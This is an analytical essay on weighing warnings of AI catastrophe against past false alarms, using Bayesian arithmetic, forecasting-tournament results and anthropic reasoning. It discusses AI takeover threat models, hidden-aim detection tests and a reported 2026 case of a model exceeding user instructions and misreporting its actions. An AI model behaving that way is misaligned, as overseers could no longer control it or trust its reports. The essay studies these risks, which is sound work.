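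The system's options differ between the two periods, as well as its capability. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to deciding whether to make your co-worker Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abused his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so you could learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI system that it had a real chance to seize power, but a system they could fool would be weaker than the one they were worried about.

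Gradual progress doesn't remove this difficulty, because there will still be a first system that could succeed. Having several superintelligent systems police one another wouldn't remove it either, because that plan would also have to work the first time.

Critics doubt that the first sign of trouble would come so late. In the discussion *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a participant who works on AI safety argued that there would be many Bobs, each somewhat more capable and with somewhat more responsibility than the last. The disaster would come as a surprise only if all of them hid their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The participant expected increasingly large failures along the way, so if humanity did lose control, it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

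Others replied that researchers can learn from every visible failure and still miss the one that matters, because even improved detection methods face the real test only once. One participant conceded that a weaker system might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success because it expected its makers to replace it. That attempt would warn people, but it would not show how a system with a 95 per cent chance of success would behave.

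I find the logic of the two periods hard to fault, but it establishes less than the title of the book.

It shows that every plan includes a step nobody can test in advance, but not how likely that step is to fail. As one participant in the same discussion remarked, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Some space probes have also worked on their first flight. Lawfare's review of the book similarly concludes that the thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

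An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives an optimistic answer to the third question. Its author expects that if an early, roughly human-level system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment before the harm occurred. If so, people would learn of the danger while they could still act on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people also have to understand the signal. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall the 1967 fire that killed Apollo 1's three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. Yudkowsky and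 Soares add that people might draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they needed to build stronger AI quickly for defence. There is a precedent in the Newfoundland cod fishery, where scientists had plenty of data and misread it.

### What happened in 2026

The best recent evidence of an early signal comes from OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety,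 Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This is what Narayanan and Kapoor said would happen. Testers found a fault before customers did, and the company cancelled the product. But the testers could catch the fault because the model did not hide its behaviour well enough. We don't know how many faults they have missed in other models, since only the ones they find become news. Cancelling a release also protects customers more than the company, which may already be running the model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger begins when a sufficiently capable system exists, whether or not anyone sells it.

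OpenAI also had a commercial reason to respond, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. This incentive is weaker when the harm falls on other people. If a company worth $1 trillion caused an accident that did $100 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most 1% of that amount. The threat of lawsuits would not deter them from risking extinction, because nobody would survive to sue.

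Competition weakens the incentive further. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Either man could slow his own company, but one reason to ask everyone to slow down is that a company that does so alone may lose its place to a rival, much as a skipper who leaves a cod in the sea loses it to another boat. A common rule could solve this problem, as catch limits can in a fishery, but a public appeal doesn't bind any company.

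Whether there is enough time depends on where the harm would start. Narayanan and Kapoor are not much troubled by METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, because they expect harm to come from using AI widely, and hospitals and banks will still adopt it slowly. Their argument is strong for accidents in such places. But slow adoption gives little protection against an attacker, as they accept in their sequel, or against a system that escapes control inside the company that built it.

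People have recovered from every AI failure so far, but both sides expected that with existing systems. So nothing that happened in 2026 tests the fourth condition for superhuman AI.

### Whether AI speeds the defence or the hazard

Software security is the best place to check whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, because flaws can be counted. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has let selected organisations use its most capable models to look for weaknesses in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic's public register listed 4,866 distinct flaws that were known to the software's maintainers but not yet marked as fixed, and only 217 marked as fixed.

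The true number of fixes is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the figures against Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 629 flaws with a published fix, including flaws whose maintainers never answered the report. That is about one in eight of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found in their own products and repaired privately. The low figure comes from VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws and so has an interest in the subject, though Cornelißen confirmed its individual numbers.

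Scanning tools now find software flaws with little effort, but people still have to check and repair them. In October Anthropic said that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws with a newer scanning tool and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, went through 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. The flaws give a clear early signal, but many maintainers of free software are volunteers and often nobody is paid to respond, so the second condition fails here.

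Better checking might help a good deal. Cornelißen runs a small project that also uses AI to look for flaws and verifies each one before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. A project of that size can choose easy cases, so its success may not carry over to tens of thousands of flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, so the backlog doesn't show that attackers are winning either. So far AI has sped up discovery far more than repair, and the harm from the flaws it discovered has been small. But attackers may soon have equally good tools and find the same flaws before maintainers fix them.

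Researchers could settle whether AI is speeding up the defence or the hazard in software by tracking the serious flaws that each new generation of models finds. For each flaw, they would record how long it takes until most users have installed a fix and how long until attackers first exploit it. AI is speeding up the defence if the time to a fix shrinks faster than the time to an attack, and the hazard if attacks come sooner while fixes take as long as before. The comparison should include hospitals, schools and small firms, which are slow to install fixes.

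For loss of control, the corresponding test is whether people get better or worse at detecting hidden aims as AI improves. One team could train a harmful aim into some models but not others. A second team would then use the best AI tools available to identify the models with the harmful aim, and both teams would repeat the test with each new generation. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that advances in AI improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself, so they should expect the second team to keep up. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect it to fall behind eventually. A steady fall in the detection rate would be strong evidence that the early signal was failing. A steady rise would be weaker evidence of safety, because people would have put the harmful aims there and none of the models would have a real opportunity to take over.

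## How much past false alarms should count

Few people will ever run tests like these. Many judge AI warnings more quickly, assuming they are wrong because earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong.

*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) made this argument with four examples. The philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the threat of nuclear war made the odds about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Ehrlich forecast mass famine, and the head of the Smithsonian Institution forecast the loss of most animal species. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell warned that a peak in oil production could bring war, starvation and possibly human extinction. Bailey concluded that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt".

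In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) drew up a similar list from predictions of war. He quotes Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that he did not believe anything could prevent a nuclear world war, and a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next one would wipe out European civilisation. The prime minister's warning is a poor example of a false alarm, because he was wrong only about the scale of the next war, which killed tens of millions of people.

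### The argument at its best

Lists like these are most useful as evidence about why people issue warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which compares fears of overpopulation, global warming and AI, suggests that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. Frightening forecasts sell books, and readers can picture a famine more easily than the thousands of small changes farmers make to avoid one. If writers issue such warnings about as often when there is no danger as when there is, a new warning is very weak evidence of danger.

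We can measure this with the **likelihood ratio**, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. To update a belief, multiply the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If experts are as likely to warn about a harmless technology as about a harmful one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a warning is no evidence that the technology is harmful. The sceptics' best claim is that the ratio is close to 1 for warnings of doom.

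A long list of false alarms can't establish that. Suppose that 10 of 100 new technologies turn out to be harmful, and that experts gave these warnings:

| | Experts warned | Nobody warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 18 | 72 | 90 |

A technology that experts warn about has a one in three chance of being harmful, compared with one in ten for a technology picked at random. The experts warned about 90 per cent of the harmful technologies and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5. Two-thirds of the warnings are still false, so a critic could find many examples. Bailey and Mueller take theirs almost entirely from the group of 18 false alarms, and nobody can work out the ratio from that group alone.

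### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in reply to someone who compared fears of AI with old fears of coffee. For every panic that came to nothing, he can name a danger that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, lead in petrol, global warming or al-Qaeda. He argues that anyone who wants past panics to count against the next warning must first show that panics are more common than neglected dangers. He thinks nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show.

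How someone found the examples also matters. A case drawn at random from all past warnings would be slight evidence, but one that a sceptic went looking for is almost no evidence, because everybody already knew that at least one false alarm had occurred.

Alexander finds the same mistake on his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander used to like the story as a lesson in humility, but he concedes that it resembles the coffee argument, because one scientist's mistake about what was impossible doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

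His list of neglected dangers has the same weakness, since he chose it to make a point. It refutes the claim that people who warn of disaster are always wrong, but it doesn't show how often they are right.

### Three counts of past warnings

A fair count needs a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. The list should include harms that nobody warned about and harmless technologies that worried nobody. For each warning, it should record how confident the forecaster was and how much harm they predicted. Cases in which people acted on the warning, as they did with CFCs, need separate treatment.

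Nobody seems to have made a count that meets all these conditions, but one by the sociologist Allan Mazur meets the first. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971 from a list that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* mentions asbestos, thalidomide, DDT and the flavouring MSG among the cases. Using decades of later evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) valid and 13 mistaken. With only 31 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 40 and 75 per cent.

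Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were true more often than those that arrived amid other health scares. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. AI warnings in 2026 fit the pattern of true warnings only partly. Many come from researchers, but often in posts and interviews, and they arrive when the public is already hearing a lot about the dangers of AI.

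In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting against a danger that did not exist. The critics were right in only four. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and another third were still unsettled. Acid rain, for example, which critics had dismissed, had damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States.

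Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if regulators had acted and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk was absent, so four in 88 is not the rate of false alarms. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led parents to refuse the vaccine, but it is not among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The study is better evidence that published lists of false alarms are unreliable than of how common false alarms are.

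One of the four was swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, and one died. Every known new strain had been followed by a major epidemic, so the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It had vaccinated 40 million people by the time it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The warning was false but reasonable given the evidence officials had.

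In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck made the count that most favours the sceptics. They gathered 79 predictions of a climate apocalypse going back to 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). On average, forecasters before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away, and those after 2000 put it 21 years away. About 43 per cent of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty.

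Some of these failures are less clear than they look. Prince Charles, whom Rode and Fischbeck call a serial failed forecaster, said in 2009 that the world had 96 months to avert an irretrievable collapse of the climate and ecosystems. That was a deadline for action, so the fact that no collapse had happened by 2017 doesn't show that he was wrong. But he replaced the expired deadline with another, and forecasters who do that give people good reason to stop listening.

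The same field produced the temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested, most of which did well. Fischbeck thinks forecasts often go wrong in moving from a climate event to its consequences, since people adapt and a higher sea need not mean an apocalyptic flood.

### Which past cases belong with AI

Forecasters call the set of past cases behind a base rate a reference class. AI warnings could belong to several:

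| Reference class | Record |
|---|---|
| All prophecies of the end of the world | None came true |
| Forecasts of disaster from scarce resources | Mostly wrong about the disaster, but nobody has counted them from a fixed list |
| Public warnings about a technology's effect on health | 18 of 31 true in Mazur's count |
| Warnings from the people who built the hazard | Too few cases for a rate |

The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) uses the widest class of forecasts, calling "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest catch cries. This class includes both a preacher who calculated a date from scripture and an engineer who has tested a machine. If two forecasts rest on unrelated methods, the failure of one is little evidence against the other.

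Recht uses a narrower class of forecasts, those based on exponential growth and computer models. He also puts climate activists in this class, though he has more sympathy for them. Including them weakens the argument, because warming has mostly followed the projections. A reader who accepts his class should expect the growth curve to be right fairly often but the predicted catastrophe to happen much less often.

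Warnings from the people building a technology are rare, and their record is mixed. In June 1945 a group of scientists working on the atomic bomb warned the American government of a nuclear arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In 1942 physicists on the same project had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that it would not. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to halt some gene-splicing experiments, and the epidemics they feared never came. The physicists could investigate the danger to the atmosphere with established physics, and the biologists could investigate theirs with small experiments. AI researchers disagree about whether they can investigate the dangers of AI in similar ways.

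People also disagree about whether building a hazard makes someone a better judge of it. Builders see evidence that outsiders don't, and a company that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its interest. But Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. A company's warning may also serve its interest by advertising how powerful the product is. A warning is better evidence when the person giving it loses something, as an employee does by resigning, though the loss shows only that the person believes the warning, not that it is accurate.

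The best way to choose a reference class is to look at why the forecasts in it failed. Resource forecasts mostly failed because people found substitutes or better methods in time. Their record should count for a lot if someone expects people to respond to AI's dangers in the same way, but for little if they expect the first serious failure to be final. Choosing a class therefore requires much the same judgement that people hoped to avoid by looking up a base rate. An honest estimate would show how much the answer varies across several classes.

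### What three safe steps are worth

Critics also count the times AI itself has not caused a catastrophe. If a step turns out to be safe, how much that should count against a warning depends on how much risk the person giving the warning claimed. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. Some people feared that sending Ukraine more powerful weapons would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. The United States sent three new kinds of weapons, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

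Suppose an observer starts with even odds between two theories. The first gives a 2 per cent chance of disaster at each step, and the second gives no chance. Three safe steps in a row have a probability of 0.98³, or about 0.94, under the first theory and 1 under the second. After seeing them, the observer should lower the probability that the first theory is right from 50 per cent to 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 1), or about 48.5 per cent.

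If the warner had claimed a 90 per cent risk at each step, three safe steps would have had a probability of only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The chance that this theory is right falls to about 0.1 per cent. The table gives the result for other claims and longer runs:

| Claimed risk at each step | After 3 safe steps | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
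| 10% | 42.2% | 25.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 0.1% | About 0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | About 0 | About 0 |

Bailey's examples differ in the same way. A reader might start with even odds between each forecast and no danger at all. Russell gave humanity a one in four chance of surviving the century, so its survival lowers the chance that he was right to 20 per cent. Ehrlich treated the famines as almost certain, so their absence nearly rules out his theory. Hubinger gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, so a decade without extinction would lower the chance that Hubinger was right only to about 47 per cent.

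Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists will be free to claim that they were 90 per cent right. They would be wrong, because survival would support a forecast of zero danger slightly better than it supported theirs. But the difference would be too small for Mueller to claim much of a victory either.

Each of these calculations tests one theory about one danger. The famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not happen. That counts heavily against his theory of food supply, but it counts against a theory of AI only to the extent that the same mistake, or the same habit of exaggeration, produced both theories.

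### Dangers that grow with capability

The calculation so far assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. For some dangers, that rate rises. Alexander gives the example of a patient who insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

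Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories about AI. On one it never becomes dangerous, and on the other the danger rises steeply across five levels of capability:

| Level | Risk at this level if the danger rises | Overall risk just before trying it | Chance that the rising theory is right, if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.5% | 49.7% |
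| 4 | 10% | 5.0% | 47.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 23.5% | 30.8% |

After three safe levels the observer has learned almost nothing, because both theories predicted safety. The overall risk at the next level is ten times what it was at the previous one, even though the safety record is longer. Only the result at level 5 clearly separates the theories, and it may come too late.

Alexander applied the argument to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. Critics said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ calculations and then 10²⁴. Both had been safe, the critics said, so nobody should listen to the advocates about 10²⁵. Alexander replied that it's reasonable to check for danger at each new size, even if the first several checks find nothing. Asking for a test at some size also doesn't mean forecasting disaster there. When OpenAI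 delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, for example, its stated worry was misuse such as fake news, not human extinction.

The defence works only if the danger rises with capability. Alexander contrasts it with an imaginary Penny Panic, who warns before every election that one party will end democracy. He sees no reason for that risk to rise from one election to the next, so each peaceful election should count equally against her. Critics of AI warnings can accept his arithmetic and still argue that AI is more like Penny's elections than the drug, because engineers improve safeguards as systems improve. If so, the danger could stay level or fall.

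### Warnings that can never fail

When a hazard is rising, people who warn about it can also easily excuse a false alarm by saying that the danger lies above whatever level AI has safely reached. Alexander is right that "maybe it will happen now" isn't a failed prediction when nothing happens, but someone who says only that can never be wrong, and so can't build up a good record.

The remedy is for warners to name the range in which they expect the danger. Suppose a warner says it lies at one of the next ten levels, each equally likely, and an observer thinks this is as likely as there being no danger at all. The risk at the first level is then 5 per cent. After five safe levels, the chance that there is any danger has fallen from 50 to 33 per cent, but the risk at the next level has risen to 6.7 per cent. The sceptic can point to the first change and the warner to the second. After ten safe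 levels the warner has to admit being wrong, which would never happen if the range had no upper limit.

Big Think's *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come* recalls that Ehrlich, at 90, still thought he had been wrong only about the dates. Stewart Brand, a former supporter, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people consider that the reason they gave was wrong. The article calls on Yudkowsky and others who predict catastrophe to answer Brand's question with a date. A level of AI capability would also work, provided others could tell when AI had reached it.

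Some people who warn of AI catastrophe do give dates. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as saying in November 2026 that there was maybe a 20 per cent chance that, within a year, AI misalignment would prevent people from going about life normally. He included disruption through death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war. If his figure and zero risk start out equally likely, a normal year would lower the probability that his figure was right from 50 to 44 per cent. Five normal years, each preceded by the same warning, would lower it to about 25 per cent.

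### What survivors can learn from surviving

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on past frequencies underestimate the likelihood of catastrophes such as human extinction, because nobody would survive to record them. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this argument against the sceptics' lists of failed prophecies.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence that the risk is low. Imagine 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 90 per cent chance of losing all its life over some long period, and 1,000 safer ones with a 10 per cent chance. At the end, about 100 dangerous planets and 900 safer ones still have life. Every surviving planet has a history free of such a catastrophe, but nine out of ten are the safer kind. The inhabitants of a surviving planet therefore have good reason to think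 that theirs is one of the safer ones.

Thomas accepts part of the opposing case. If each eruption has some chance of ending all life, the geological record on planets where life survived will tend to show fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce. But survival is also evidence of a low rate, and he calculates that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is about the right estimate.

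His opponents answer that the dead can't observe anything, so the evidence could only have come out one way. Suppose Sarah fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and catches only large fish. She learns nothing about small fish, since she couldn't have caught any. Thomas says that this depends on how she got the net. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in that pond, its wide holes are good evidence that there are no small ones. People's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

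Thomas's argument seems stronger, and it removes an easy excuse for failed prophecies of extinction. It doesn't make a record without catastrophe strong evidence of safety, though. The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, applies ordinary updating to 62 years without a nuclear war and concludes that people should modestly lower their estimate of the yearly risk. If a yearly risk of 5 per cent and no risk at all start out equally likely, 62 safe years reduce the probability of the 5 per cent risk to about 4 per cent. If the alternative to no risk is instead a yearly risk of 1 per cent, its probability falls only to about 35 per cent.

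Dynomight adds that a clean record can't outweigh a strong reason for fear. Someone who has juggled chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident has not shown that doing so is safe. The dispute about survivorship matters less for AI than for asteroids, because highly capable systems have existed for only a few years. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent a year, there would be an 86 per cent chance of getting through three years without one.

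### Counting near misses

People can also study disasters that almost happened. *Introduction: Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* reports that the United States officially recognises 32 "Broken Arrows", the Pentagon's term for its worst accidents with nuclear weapons. Such a list is useful, but anyone who counts near misses has to say what each one nearly led to, because a bomb lost at sea is a near miss for an accidental explosion, not for a world war.

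It is harder to say how near the Cold War's close calls came to nuclear war. In a conversation reproduced in *nuclear war anthropics*, an interviewer says she would have given many of them a 25 per cent chance of ending in one. The chance of getting through ten such incidents would be about 6 per cent. Either the world was very lucky or the estimates were too high, and her guest agrees that such a high combined risk suggests a mistake in the estimates. The post's own explanation is that survivors should expect a past full of narrow escapes. On Thomas's view, the better conclusion is that many of the escapes were less narrow than they looked.

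Investigators can make some progress by counting the safeguards that failed in each incident and those that remained. AI companies could publish the same counts whenever a system gets past one of its controls, along with the number of systems they tested. Without that number, readers couldn't tell whether a rise in reported near misses meant more danger or just more careful testing.

### Discounting the person and discounting the argument

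Past false alarms are a reason to trust someone's warnings less, but they don't make the danger any smaller than it was before the latest warning. Alexander learned this from his own mistake about President Biden. Republicans said in 2020 and 2022 that Biden had dementia, but he then performed well in public. When they said it again in 2024, Alexander ignored them. He still thinks he was right to distrust them, but by his figures a man of Biden's age has about a 4 per cent chance of developing dementia each year. Two years had passed since Alexander last considered the question, so he should have put the chance at about 8 per cent, whatever the Republicans said.

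The same rule applies to any discredited warning. Suppose a reader thinks a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening, hears an expert say 50 per cent, and moves to 10 per cent in response. If the expert then proves unreliable, the reader should go back to 2 per cent. Going to zero would treat the expert's unreliability as evidence that the disaster won't happen.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) treats the two questions separately when discussing Jacob Coxon. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, rejects the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but he defends Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee and a Democratic operative. Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years, so Marcus accepts him as a witness to what their staff believe. Marcus thinks some of Coxon's other claims are speculative or outside Coxon's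 expertise.

The more a claim relies on trust, the more it matters who makes it. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, based partly on things he has seen inside Anthropic that outsiders can't check, so his forecasting record and his reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger are relevant. If many of his colleagues give similar numbers after years of talking to one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that safety methods must work the first time needs much less trust, because readers can examine every step, and a record of failed forecasts like Ehrlich's would not make it weaker.

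## Updating on near-term results

Readers have to take an estimate such as Hubinger's partly on trust, so it would help to know whether people who forecast the next few years well also judge the rest of the century well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, made the largest attempt to find out with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100.

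### Paying people to forecast extinction

An ordinary tournament, like a bet, can't reward anyone for having foreseen extinction. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The organisers therefore also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and who accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. They hoped that people with these skills would also be reliable long-range forecasters, but they can check this only as the later questions fall due.

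The median estimates for the period to 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of this correlation makes sense, since AI might help someone start a pandemic, but the pattern also suggests that people judge all three risks using a general view of how fragile the world is.

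Such small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

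Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if the participants were looking for support for what they already believed and were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

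The last finding is weaker evidence against the worried group than it seems, because many people assume that others think much as they do. When most estimates in a group are low, people who assume this will predict the group's estimates better if their own is also low, whether or not the low estimates are correct.

Participants offered more mundane explanations in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for a reply, and knew team members only as anonymous usernames. About 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement work on extinction risks. The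 experts' median is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
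| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, including the Olympiad gold that also decided Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano. But the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI improves. But all four came from language models improving faster than people expected, so together they are probably worth little more than a single ratio of two to four.

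Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

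In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. One explanation that would fit both sets of results is that people who specialise in a technology tend to expect a lot of it. This is simpler than the explanation that the experts understood their subject better, which someone who saw only the AI results might conclude.

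Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them near the bottom 3 per cent of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

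The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. They are a sensible starting point for a question about next year's hydrogen price. They can't help estimate the risk of extinction, because a no-change rule gives it a probability of zero and would score perfectly in every year that extinction didn't happen.

### Accuracy and worry

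The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

Sceptics can't defend the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by pointing to their general skill, because more skilled forecasters in the tournament did not tend to give lower estimates. Nor can AI experts defend their own estimate of 3 per cent by pointing to their better forecasts of AI test scores, since those were forecasts of how capable AI would be rather than of what it would do.

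The result makes a strong correlation between forecasting skill and worry about long-range risk unlikely, but a modest one in either direction could have gone unnoticed. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 to stand out clearly from chance, and the dropouts would raise that threshold. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look weaker. If differences in skill explained only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as 0.15.

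The choice of questions also matters. The participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators, so the outcomes could reveal little about which group to trust. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI.

The outcomes themselves are still informative, because the null result only concerns whom to believe. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2 per cent chance of Olympiad gold should now expect faster progress in AI, even if nobody's score on that question is much evidence about extinction.

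### An advantage that lasted 25 years

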